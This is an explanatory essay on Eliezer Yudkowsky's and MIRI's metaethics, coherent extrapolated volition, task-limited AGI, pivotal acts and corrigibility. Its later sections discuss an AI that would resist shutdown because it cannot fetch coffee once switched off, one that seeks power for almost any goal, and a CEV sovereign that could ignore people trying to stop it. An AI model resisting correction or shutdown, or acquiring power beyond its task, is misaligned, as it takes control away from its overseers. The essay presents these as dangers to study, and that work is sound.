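# MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky on avoiding philosophy in the first superintelligence

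## The value question and Yudkowsky's account of moral words

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Whoever builds one will either give it a goal or end up with a machine that has one anyway. Giving it a good goal seems to require answers to ethical questions that philosophers still dispute, such as whether happiness is the only thing worth having for its own sake, how much the welfare of animals counts, and whether a larger population is better. A builder who privately settled such a question and wrote the answer into the machine might permanently settle it for everyone.

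Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, has worked on this problem since the early 2000s. He helped found the Singularity Institute, a California nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), human intelligence let people develop tools for controlling their surroundings, and a superintelligent system would probably develop tools of its own. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the institute, argue that people might be unable to stop such a system, so a difference between its goals and theirs could be disastrous.

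Yudkowsky and MIRI have responded to the value question in three ways. The oldest is to defer it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine work out what humanity would want on reflection. Tarleton (2010), in a later paper with the same main title, gives the motive, which is to avoid the "numerous philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties" of building in any particular moral theory. From about 2015, Yudkowsky and MIRI also advised narrowing the task, so that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work) would carry out limited orders and leave the large questions for later. The third response is their view that people must do some of the philosophy before they build anything.

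All of this depends on whether the question "what is right?" has an answer, and whether that answer exists outside human minds. If the question has no answer, deferring it is pointless. If the answer exists outside human minds, a clever enough machine might find it unaided. Yudkowsky once took this second possibility seriously and thought it was a duty to be ready to obey an external morality if one turned up, but he had changed his mind by 2008.

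### Rightness as a fixed computation

He set out the new view that year in a long series of blog posts that readers call the metaethics sequence. Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. The central post, *The Meaning of Right*, starts with a child tied to a railway track. If it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, it is also right to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string. Each act gets its value from the result it leads to. If asked why the child should live, people can cite some further benefit or a general rule about children, but each answer invites the same question again, and eventually the justifications run out.

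In part of the post, Yudkowsky argues against his younger self, who thought it followed that we could be wrong about everything. Someone who knew nothing about morality would have no grounds for rejecting the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". The sceptic does reject it, so he or she must already know something about what the word "right" excludes.

To explain how a mind might produce such a word, Yudkowsky then imagines a simple program that plans how to save a child. It searches forward from its available actions and labels every situation it can reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and labels whatever leads to them. When a situation has both labels, the program has a plan. The backward label has the same function as "should" in human thought.

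A label of this kind can be accurate even though nothing in the physical world corresponds to it directly. Suppose your brain tagged every group of objects with its remainder on division by 5. Seventeen stones would get the same tag as two stones. The tag isn't on the stones themselves, but 17 still leaves a remainder of 2, even if you misjudge it. Yudkowsky thinks rightness is a property like that, with a vastly larger computation behind it, which people use constantly but nobody can write down. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great deal else, including the arguments that would change a person's mind.

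Let R(p, x) be the verdict on situation x under person p's standards. Yudkowsky holds that when a speaker uses the word "right", the first input is already fixed, so the word means r(x) = R(this speaker now, x), which takes only a situation as its input. If "right" meant R instead, the verdict could change whenever the person did.

Suppose someone slips the speaker a pill that creates a desire to kill people. R(speaker after the pill, killing) is now approval, but r(killing) is unchanged because its definition doesn't refer to the altered brain. The drugged speaker might kill, and it would be wrong. As Yudkowsky puts it, something other than morality would then be controlling the person's actions.

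Yudkowsky applies the same account to the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. On his account, the AI has no view of ethics, not even a mistaken one. It computes which actions lead to paperclips, perhaps without error, and a moral argument will not stop it because nothing in its design responds to one. Yudkowsky openly gives up the hope of moral arguments that would persuade every possible mind. This is a real drawback for anyone who thinks a valid moral argument ought to move any reasonable listener. It is also the part of the theory most clearly useful to engineers, because it implies that they should not expect an AI to behave well just because it is intelligent.

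The philosopher G. E. Moore raised a familiar objection to definitions of this sort. Whatever property someone offers as the meaning of "good", one can still sensibly ask whether that property is good. Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same computation, so a person who could write both out in full would see only A = A. On his account, the question feels open because nobody can write them out.

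### Extrapolated volition

Many readers did not understand the posts. Several commenters got stuck at the one-place function, and others asked for a summary. Yudkowsky later wrote of "the partial failure of the metaethics sequence" in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser, who was planning years of work on the subject. He was conceding only a failure of explanation, since he still believed that he had resolved the confusion and that only some people had understood the write-up.

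In another attempt, *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky imagines a table with a heap of two apples and a heap of three. Multiplying the two numbers gives 6, but nobody could find that 6 by grinding up the table, or even the universe. The most exact version is on Arbital, a website of technical explanations to which Yudkowsky contributed many pages about AI. According to its page *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, "right", for one person at one moment, names a logical constant, the result of running an extrapolation process on that person. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and perhaps more self-control.

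In one of the page's examples, a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring lemonade because the friend would ask for it if they could see the shelf. In another, someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. In a third, someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, might stop wanting to after seeing how much of the motive was bitterness. An argument must be valid to count, not just change the person's mind, since a superintelligence might find patterns of spinning spirals that hack a human brain.

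The pill still makes no difference, because your brain determines which constant you are talking about, and altering your brain would only make you act on a different one. Similarly, if a superintelligence told you how many grains of sand you would count on a beach with all its information and plenty of time, you would learn how many grains are there, even though your brain does not decide the number. And if a trustworthy AI told you that after long thought you would not want to eat cows, you would learn something about whether eating cows is right.

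This lets someone hand over a question without knowing its answer. It isn't enough to tell a machine to do what is right: "you need to put an actual computable question in there, not a word". Yudkowsky explained the point with chess, in a comment under an article by Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88. Telling a chess program to "make good moves" or "make wise and well-informed moves" is useless. A rule that picks out winning positions is useful, even though no computer can search the whole game, because programmers then know what they are trying to approximate. For volition, the AI would build a predictive model of how a person decides, replace the person's beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. A thirsty person who mistakes a glass of bleach for water would reach for the bleach in the first run and for water in the second.

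The analogy makes the theory look a little more complete than it is, because programmers can state the rules for winning at chess exactly, while nobody has stated the rules for extrapolating a person. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the discussion under *Morality Isn't Logical*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. He said that he had not given morality an "effective" description, meaning roughly one that a computer could follow, and claimed only that such a description exists. A builder who accepts the theory therefore knows what form the question has but still has to write it.

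### Objections and replies

Different people may be asking different questions when they use moral words. The philosopher Richard Chappell raised this objection early on, and Yudkowsky quotes him in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob's "wrong" refers to Bob's standard, Sally can agree that his standard forbids abortion, and the two aren't disagreeing. But they obviously are, so Chappell thinks Yudkowsky must be analysing something other than morality.

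Yudkowsky protested that moral disagreement, error and progress were the very things that had driven him to the theory. His fuller answer is in *The Meaning of Right*. Two people in a moral argument are comparing rough approximations to what each would believe with all the facts and a million years to think, and those endpoints may lie much closer together than the present quarrel suggests. Humans have similar brains. If three people find a pie, the thought of giving a third to each will occur to all of them. (A psychopath who demands the whole pie is not thereby offering a rival theory of fairness.)

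That probably resolves most disputes, and it may resolve Bob and Sally's. But it relies on an assumption about human psychology, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the assumption always holds. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* concedes that every human embodying the same moral questions "seems unlikely". If two people's constants differ, the theory has to say that they are in conflict but don't disagree about what is right, and Chappell's complaint still applies. The theory also leaves open whose constant a machine should act on, which is a problem for the design of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the 2004 proposal to act on what people's extrapolated volitions agree about.

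Critics made the related objection that, on this view, people can know before any inquiry that their own fundamental values are right. This is unfair as a claim about present values, which the theory allows may be badly mistaken. But it does seem true of the values at the end of the extrapolation, because the theory leaves no standard by which those could be wrong.

Dai's objection goes deeper, because it threatens the theory even for a single person. Someone who has checked a proof in a consistent mathematical system can accept the theorem without worrying about a proof of the opposite, but people often overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments. The same person might end up with entirely different convictions after hearing the arguments in another order or in another mood. For all anyone knows, a person thinking about fairness is on a "random walk" from one conclusion to the next.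 In that case extrapolation has many possible endpoints, and there is no single constant that "right" refers to.

Rob Bensinger answered that bad reasoning about a topic doesn't show that good reasoning about it is impossible. The Pythagoreans reasoned about numbers without clear definitions and quarrelled over whether irrational numbers exist, but later mathematicians were able to make the subject precise. Dai agreed, but said the original claim had been the weaker one that people do not yet know how to reason carefully about morality, and may turn out to be unable to. Researchers in decision theory also lack an agreed definition of what they seek, but they can expect the right theory to be fairly simple, which guides the search. If human values are complex, as Yudkowsky himself maintains, moral philosophers lack that guidance. Dai also asked how moral arguments and implicit reasons for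 action become a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), since Yudkowsky had spoken of all three without giving the procedure.

In another comment, Dai wrote that a typical person's morality might show no coherence when extrapolated. Yudkowsky's "right" would then refer to nothing, but Dai thought the word should still mean something in that case. Dai argued that the correct answer must be at least as good as the person's present preferences, and that "nothing" is worse than they are.

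The reply on Arbital is that someone with incoherent preferences can still be helped. A person might prefer onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these choices, but a friend could still let the person pick from all three at once, or make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. If an extrapolation came out incoherent everywhere, the builder would most likely have chosen a silly way to extrapolate. But this reply appeals to a prior sense of which methods are silly, and the theory was supposed to explain what such judgements refer to. Dai remained unpersuaded and later wrote, as part of a wider dispute with MIRI about unsolved philosophy, that Yudkowsky had been too confident in his metaethics.

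The view closely resembles what academic philosophers call the ideal-adviser theory, which identifies what is good for you with what a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to want. The theory uses the informed self's advice rather than its own desires because that self has different needs. Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up the showtimes, but a self who knows everything has no wish to look them up. The approach fits ordinary reflection well. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On the limits of idealized values* that people do ask what they would think if they understood a situation better, or if some emotion weren't blinding them.

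Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and crazy88 discuss his objections with Yudkowsky's proposal in mind. A person's outlook changes over time, so there will be many idealised advisers, one for each moment, and they may contradict each other. Sobel also holds that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can spoil a person's judgement of another. The best remedy he finds is an adviser who lives each life, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But with all those memories, the adviser might be unable to weigh the lives properly and might have gone mad. The adviser might also regard the actual person's life as we might regard our own after severe brain damage, and recommend death.

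Yudkowsky replied to these objections in comments on the article. He traced the recommendation of death to a human habit of judging gains and losses relative to one's current situation, with losses weighing about twice as much as gains. He argued that such judgements are inconsistent, so any workable extrapolation would have to convert them into judgements about outcomes, which should remove the adviser's horror. He also doubted that living a life makes one the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but that would not be a reason to give him heroin. He granted that this last reply only moves Sobel's difficulty into the unsolved problem of specifying the extrapolation. To handle the crowd of advisers, he pointed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament, in which many extrapolated versions of a person vote and trade.

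Muehlhauser and crazy88 think the parliament escapes every objection except the one about death. But they also worry that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive that person insane, a parliament chosen at random would have mostly insane members. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, objects to an earlier step in Sobel's argument, the assumption that the ideal judge must never err, because hardly any moral system could meet that standard.

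The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise desires. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct, even with a flat battery. Likewise, improving a person's desires makes sense if they track some independent truth about value, but idealising theories deny that there is one. Despite his earlier attack, Sobel defended idealising on this point in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). He says it lets desires respond to what the options are really like, as a taster cleanses the palate between flavours of ice cream. That justifies the extra knowledge in Yudkowsky's recipe, but less clearly the extra self-control, and Arbital leaves open which parts of a self ought to control which others. Enoch grants that his argument does not count against theories that set out to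 revise ordinary moral thinking. Yudkowsky's theory is arguably one of them, since he presents it as a rescue of confused intuitions.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue mainly that ideal-adviser theories and CEV have different purposes. Ideal-adviser theorists want to define what is good for a person, while extrapolating one person's volition, as a step within CEV, only has to give the machine a decent estimate of it. A parliament might be a poor definition of the good and still a useful guide to it. This is a fair defence for an engineer, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky's account of moral words. That account defines rightness as what the extrapolation yields, which leaves no independent standard for the extrapolation to estimate.

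## Coherent extrapolated volition: letting a process answer the value questions

Besides defining moral words, extrapolation has a more modest use in helping someone who is mistaken. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky introduces volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A respects his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

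Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and the kind of person he became might depend on how that education went. Yet some of his present wishes apply. He wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system is.

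CEV applies this kind of question to all living humans at once. The paper defines it in a long sentence that Yudkowsky calls poetic, in which each phrase stands for an instruction. "Knew more" covers the case of Fred and the boxes. "Thought faster" covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a simpler way after another week of thought.

The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the danger. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. The murder is therefore not part of his volition. Under "had grown up farther together", the machine models people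 developing in one another's company, because argument and social life help them become kinder.

Two more phrases concern agreement. The machine should leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, and look for what people share where their wishes conflict. Yudkowsky has explained that "coherent" means only that the machine should act on the parts that do cohere, not that everyone will agree in the end. The last two phrases let people's volitions determine which of their own desires count, and let the whole procedure rewrite or replace itself.

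Yudkowsky expects a good deal of agreement, because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would disown. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud hates the other, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes add up. These appealing examples don't show how most people would turn out.

### When the process may act

The paper uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. You would readily accept a short-distance result, need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance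 one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

Coherence is strong agreement among many volitions that have little spread or muddle, without strong opposition from others. A majority isn't enough, since a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear one held by 10%.

The process also needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, because requiring one narrow outcome rules out far more futures than banning it does. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's volition turns out too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should leave the problem alone, call a programmer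 or shut down rather than guess.

### A starting procedure

Programmers still have to write the first version, which Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic. It only has to be good enough to answer one very hard question: what procedure for extrapolating volition would people want? In its most general form, the question is what code humanity wants to run, and that code might not extrapolate anyone's volition or even be an AI. The programmers should aim for perfection but don't need to achieve it, because a satisfactory procedure can find a better one.

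In a mailing-list message of June 2004, Yudkowsky added that the procedure is meant to work out what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, which is broader than what it would want. People don't behave as if they were maximising any consistent quantity, so there may be no list of human wants to copy. A machine with the fixed goal of satisfying human wants might also alter humans to make them easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky's machine would instead treat its own decisions, including those about its own code, as an approximation of humankind's.

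Yudkowsky exclaimed in the CEV paper, "This essay is already obsolete!", because he had noticed that he was confusing a starting procedure with what he calls a Nice Place to Live, meaning a world that CEV would go on governing. The rules about coherence and influence, including the greater caution about acting than about refraining, belong mainly to a Nice Place to Live. In a starting procedure they could make it too hard for people to agree on replacing the programmers' first attempt, so he made them optional. This complaint is much narrower than the common report that he dropped CEV within days of publishing it. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong also once stated that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately.

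He did say he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. But the later *Arbital* page still defends CEV as the ideal goal for an advanced AI, provided its builders are extremely confident that they can give it such a complicated goal. In his later view, CEV is not a goal for the first advanced AI. The LessWrong entry, as last edited in April 2026, no longer contains the sentence about obsolescence.

### The argument for deferring

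The case for all this machinery can be set out as four premises.

1. The programmers may be wrong about morality, perhaps in ways they can't detect.
2. They have no special right to decide the future for everyone else.
3. A goal written into a superintelligence may last for ever, and then any mistake in it will too.
4. People can specify a procedure for improving on present moral opinions without first settling which opinions are correct.

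If all four are true, the programmers should write the procedure and keep their own moral conclusions out of it. Yudkowsky argues openly for the first three. The conclusion depends just as much on the fourth, and most objections to CEV are objections to that claim.

Arbital supports the first and third premises by asking what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had relied on their own values, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Asking it to predict what people would believe a thousand years later wouldn't have helped, because the machine would affect those beliefs. And if the machine did nothing, people might try to modify their own brains in the meantime and accidentally leave themselves blissed out. The Greeks needed a way to tell which changes of mind are improvements, and Yudkowsky's test is whether the change comes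 from new facts, more arguments or better self-knowledge. We may be in the same position as the Greeks. The 2004 paper lists sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that our descendants might see the way we see slavery.

For the second premise, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. He could tell them to adopt his values, but they would refuse, just as he would refuse to adopt theirs. The only advice worth giving is advice that each side would also want the other to follow. He thinks that advice would be to distrust your present self, extrapolate a wiser one, and include the whole world, and he follows it himself. A character called Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, fails to persuade Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky deletes the adviser's name from any advice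 before reading it.

The best support for the fourth premise is the Arbital page's example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither wants to program the other's number into an AI, and neither would accept a figure halfway between. But both could accept an AI that weighs evidence by the rules of probability and prefers simple theories, because each expects such an AI to arrive at his own number. Likewise, people who disagree about ethics might agree on a way of extrapolating everyone's volition, especially before they know the result.

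The comparison with physics is weakened by the fact that no instrument can settle a moral claim. Physicists trust their method because its results keep matching new measurements, but extrapolation has no such record. People who disagree about ethics also often disagree about whether extrapolation is the right method. For example, someone who takes moral truth from scripture may see no reason to care what a better-informed self would want.

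### Whether to count animals

Under CEV, a programmer who believes that animal suffering matters a great deal should not write that belief into the machine. If people would come to share the belief on reflection, CEV will protect animals anyway, and if they wouldn't, the programmer may have been mistaken. Yudkowsky adds that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty should be able to prevent it, because few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence.

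Although that settles how the machine learns whether animals matter, the programmers must still decide, before they switch it on, whether to include animals among those whose volitions it extrapolates. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving them out. First, including animals could make an error permanent. Second, animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and they might outvote humans in favour of a world in which they rule over other suffering animals. Third, some people don't care about animals, so those who do should use some of their own influence to protect them.

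Yudkowsky sees that the first two reasons would also justify excluding everyone but the builders, who could say that including the rest of humanity might be an error and that other people's wishes might be horrible. He therefore relies on the third reason and on the political fact that animals are not funding the project, permitting it or getting angry about it. People can agree to include "everyone alive now" without much negotiation.

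But young children and uncontacted tribes can't support or oppose the project either, and he includes them. He says that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, and that they will live in the future the machine shapes. Both reasons apply to chimpanzees too. He also mentions that relatives might take offence if these people were left out, and that including all living humans keeps the boundary simple. These are better reasons for stopping at humans, but they have little to do with justice. The 2004 paper would let the first electorate, which excludes chimpanzees, decide whether to admit them to the next one.

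### Who sets the weights

Seth Baum (2020), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues more generally that society has no single combined ethical view for an AI to find, so designers have to choose whose views count, how to identify them and how to combine them. In CEV, the case of animals concerns the first choice, the phrases about knowing more and growing up together concern the second, and the rules about coherence concern the third. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum points out that people could also change the result by changing the society's makeup, through fertility policy or even genocide.

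The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pressed the point about weights in a comment on the Arbital page. One person wants equal weight for everyone alive, another wants to include every creature that a machine could extrapolate, a rich person wants weight to follow present influence, and others would include the dead or future generations. Christiano doesn't think any of these options is obvious enough to end the argument. If the aim is to avoid a fight, it is natural to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to defect. Equal weights do the opposite, because they greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

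A superintelligence might create so much wealth that nobody minds how it is divided. Christiano accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the wider world, and those wishes compete for the same resources, however plentiful. Someone, presumably Yudkowsky, replied to the comment by pointing to new sections of the page, but doubted that they would satisfy Christiano. They probably shouldn't satisfy him, since they defend one boundary without showing that the alternatives are less fair.

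Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He argued that a starting procedure can correct its own faults. This defence works only if different reasonable starting procedures lead to roughly the same outcome, and he allowed that they might not. In that case he was content with any outcome that was good to live in, though few people who expected to lose from the choice of procedure would agree.

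The objection also applies to other alignment methods. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik note in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that these methods tend to combine people's values too, often without making this explicit. CEV at least makes the choice visible to critics. But the programmers have still done some moral philosophy, so the fourth premise is true only in a weaker form, which is that they can leave many moral questions open but must decide who answers them.

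### Selfish majorities

Even a fair vote could go badly. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky considers what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to be kind. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would give up nothing by allowing it. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but refused to adjust the procedure to exclude it, because a builder who adjusts the procedure until it gives the right answer is relying on their own judgment instead of deferring to the procedure.

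Yudkowsky allowed the builders to veto the outcome but not to adjust it. They might appoint a Last Judge, one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. After a no, they may try another procedure, though he suggests a limit of about three tries. The judge's job would be horrible. An American of 1800 shown the year 2000 might have rejected it over interracial marriage, and the Greeks might have rejected any future without glorious deaths. But if nobody looks, a programming error could go unnoticed until it killed everyone.

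Arbital later proposed a three-stage check. The machine first works out everyone's CEV. It then works out the CEV of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, which can only accept or reject the first. If it rejects the first, the machine extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would act alone and without concern for others if they had unchecked power. Anyone this filter removes has weak grounds for complaint, because they were willing to ignore everyone else. If the contributors' CEV rejects this fallback too, the machine shuts down.

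The last argument is good, but the check gives contributors a veto that nobody else has. The filter also does more than an off switch would, because it makes concern for others a condition of having a say. Most people would probably approve of that condition, but it is still a moral principle that the programmers chose.

Nobody knows how much cruelty would survive reflection. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) argues that dictators do many of their worst acts to stay in power and would not need to do them once they were secure. Habryka also argues that the harm they did would outweigh the good only if they kept creating new people to torture. Commenters replied that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that a zealot might still want a hell after ceasing to believe in God. In the discussion of a reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably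 quite bad*, one commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, but nobody in either discussion had a way to test such claims.

### Bargaining with fanatics

Under one version of CEV, one per cent of people could be enough to ruin everything. Arbital suggests settling conflicts with Bostrom's parliament, in which delegates for each person bargain over what the machine should do. The delegates must act as though one randomly drawn vote will decide the matter, although no draw takes place. Without that rule, any firm majority could do whatever it liked to the rest.

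In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the machine can devise, giving it a small chance of happening, unless the other delegates offer them something they prefer to that chance. The other delegates fear it so much that they agree to a lesser punishment that is certain. The lesser punishment can still be appalling if the machine can devise something far worse.

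Yudkowsky's own version of the example makes the arithmetic easy. Let nothing at all be worth 0 and heaven be worth 1 to an ordinary person. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that the other 99% would create heaven. If bargaining fails, the imagined draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

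to each person outside the group. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give the fanatics every resource in the universe in return for a promise not to build the hell. If the hell is 1,000 times as bad, the draw is worth −9.01, and they would accept a settlement nine times as bad as heaven is good. The fanatics needn't be bluffing, and the outcome doesn't depend on any mistake in extrapolating them.

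In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator, but he didn't say what to start from instead. Cederborg proposes that the machine ignore any preference about a person unless it counts as concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat. Cederborg also concludes that nobody should launch any AI that simply does what a group wants, since each member would have almost no influence over which of the group's wishes about them the AI adopts.

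The proposed rule closely resembles one Yudkowsky rejected in 2004. A reader worried that CEV could coerce individuals and wanted a guarantee against it. Yudkowsky answered that writing in such rights would amount to taking over the world, and that if he listed ten of them he would get at least three wrong. He also argued that a collective procedure can choose to give individuals full control over their own lives, while an individual procedure can never switch to a collective one. Cederborg's example shows the risk of leaving such rights out, because a collective procedure with a bad bargaining rule may never choose to give individuals that control. Yudkowsky writes in his note that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

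## Building a task-limited system first

Yudkowsky's main answer to the dangers of CEV has been to leave it for a second project and first build a *task AGI*, a limited system that follows orders. If told to paint a car pink, it would paint the car and then stop. Bostrom calls this kind of system a genie. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts a task AGI with a *sovereign*, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. An AI running CEV would be a sovereign.

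Painting cars wouldn't stop the other companies building AI, and one of them might soon turn on a lethal system. The plan therefore depends on a *pivotal act*, a single action large enough to end the immediate danger from other AI projects. Yudkowsky's usual example, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, is to burn all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power the real act would need, because every pivotal act he knows of is too far from accepted opinion to propose in public. Once the danger was over, people could take their time over CEV.

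### Why a task should be easier

A task AGI can ask its users what they meant, before it starts and while it works. Asking helps only if the AI notices that an order is ambiguous, as Arbital concedes. It also helps less with a pivotal act than with a car. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a plan for a pivotal act would rely on facts that humans don't know, so they couldn't work out all its consequences by reading it. Users could still explain what they wanted, but they couldn't safely approve the plan just because it looked fine.

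Builders can also limit the machine's power, since it needs only enough to do the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Arbital's *Limited AGI* proposes leaving a dangerous search unrun, which is safer than running it and hoping for a good answer. Limiting power is hard for two reasons. More power is useful for almost any goal, so the AI would have many reasons to acquire it. And a general intelligence doesn't have separate parts for thinking about cars and about planes, so engineers can't build each ability to a different strength. Yudkowsky later added that no weak pivotal act exists. Anything able to stop every other AI project is dangerous, he argued, so even a limited AI would be powerful enough to kill everyone.

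The other two advantages are more defensible. One is that a task ends, provided the builders define success so that further effort doesn't keep raising the score. An AI that scored higher the more certain it was that the car was pink might guard the car forever. The other is that a single task is easier to describe than everything people value. Describing "cure cancer" to a machine in a way that rules out killing the patients is hard, but probably much easier than describing all of ethics.

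According to Arbital, these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky still wanted researchers to think about sovereigns first. He thought that people who start with task AGIs tend to drop problems too early, while people who start with sovereigns are more likely to produce a complete list of problems and can then check each task AGI design against it. This partly explains why he went on developing CEV after advising against it as a first project.

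### Why CEV should wait

Arbital gives several reasons why CEV is too hard for a first attempt. An AI running it would have an open-ended mission, with all the usual dangers of a machine that acts alone. Its goal would also be strange because it refers to itself. Phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated and already involve value judgements, so programmers probably couldn't write them directly in code.

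To have a machine carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), its builders would have to teach it goals through a stack of systems. The bottom layer is a system that can learn goals from people. It learns to do what its users mean, using what it knows about their intentions, and the users then tell it to carry out CEV. A fault in a lower layer could spoil everything above it, and the arrangement lasts only until the AI first rewrites itself. The builders would have to get all this right on the first machine smarter than a human.

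Yudkowsky thought CEV might be a good first target if it turned out to be formally simpler than it looks and AGI were unusually far away, leaving time for a great deal of safety work. If AGI was 20 years off or less, he thought it wiser to build a task AGI with a fairly simple pivotal act. CEV could still be useful in the meantime as something rival groups agreed in advance to try next.

The condition now looks hard to meet even for a task-limited system. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it wouldn't kill everyone, could take at least half as long.

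Some researchers suspect that CEV is the easier target. What an agent wants may have a short mathematical definition, whereas "without undesirable side effects" covers a long list of human concerns. This is a serious objection, but a short definition wouldn't much help builders teach CEV to an AI. They would have to collect their data while the AI was still weak, from people who make predictable mistakes, and then rely on it in situations nobody had faced. They might also have only months or a few years before a rival built something worse, so CEV could be out of reach in the time available even if it is simpler in principle.

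Point 24 of *AGI Ruin* warns against mixing the two approaches. A sovereign built for CEV would want exactly what people would want on reflection, so it could safely ignore anyone who tried to stop it. The alternative is a *corrigible* AI, one that lets its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. It wouldn't share all their values, so its safety would depend on it letting them intervene. Someone who blurs the two can always answer an objection to one design by relying on a property that only the other has. If the objection is that human values are too complicated to teach, they can reply that the operators will correct the AI's mistakes. If the objection is that a capable AI will resist correction, they can reply that an AI with good values will cooperate.

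Yudkowsky thinks both approaches fail at present. CEV is too complicated to teach on the first try. Corrigibility is simpler, and he considers it less unworkable than CEV, but still "lethally unworkable", because it conflicts with almost any other goal. An AI can't fetch the coffee, for example, once someone has switched it off. MIRI's researchers looked for a formula describing an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself, and they didn't find one. Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility to taking a system that has learned arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The lesson may hold on the training problems, but it will probably fail on new ones.

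### One task worked through

By 2022 Yudkowsky had set aside almost all moral philosophy for the first AGI. He wrote that trolley problems are not an interesting part of the subject, and that if anyone survives, the builders have solved alignment. He would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

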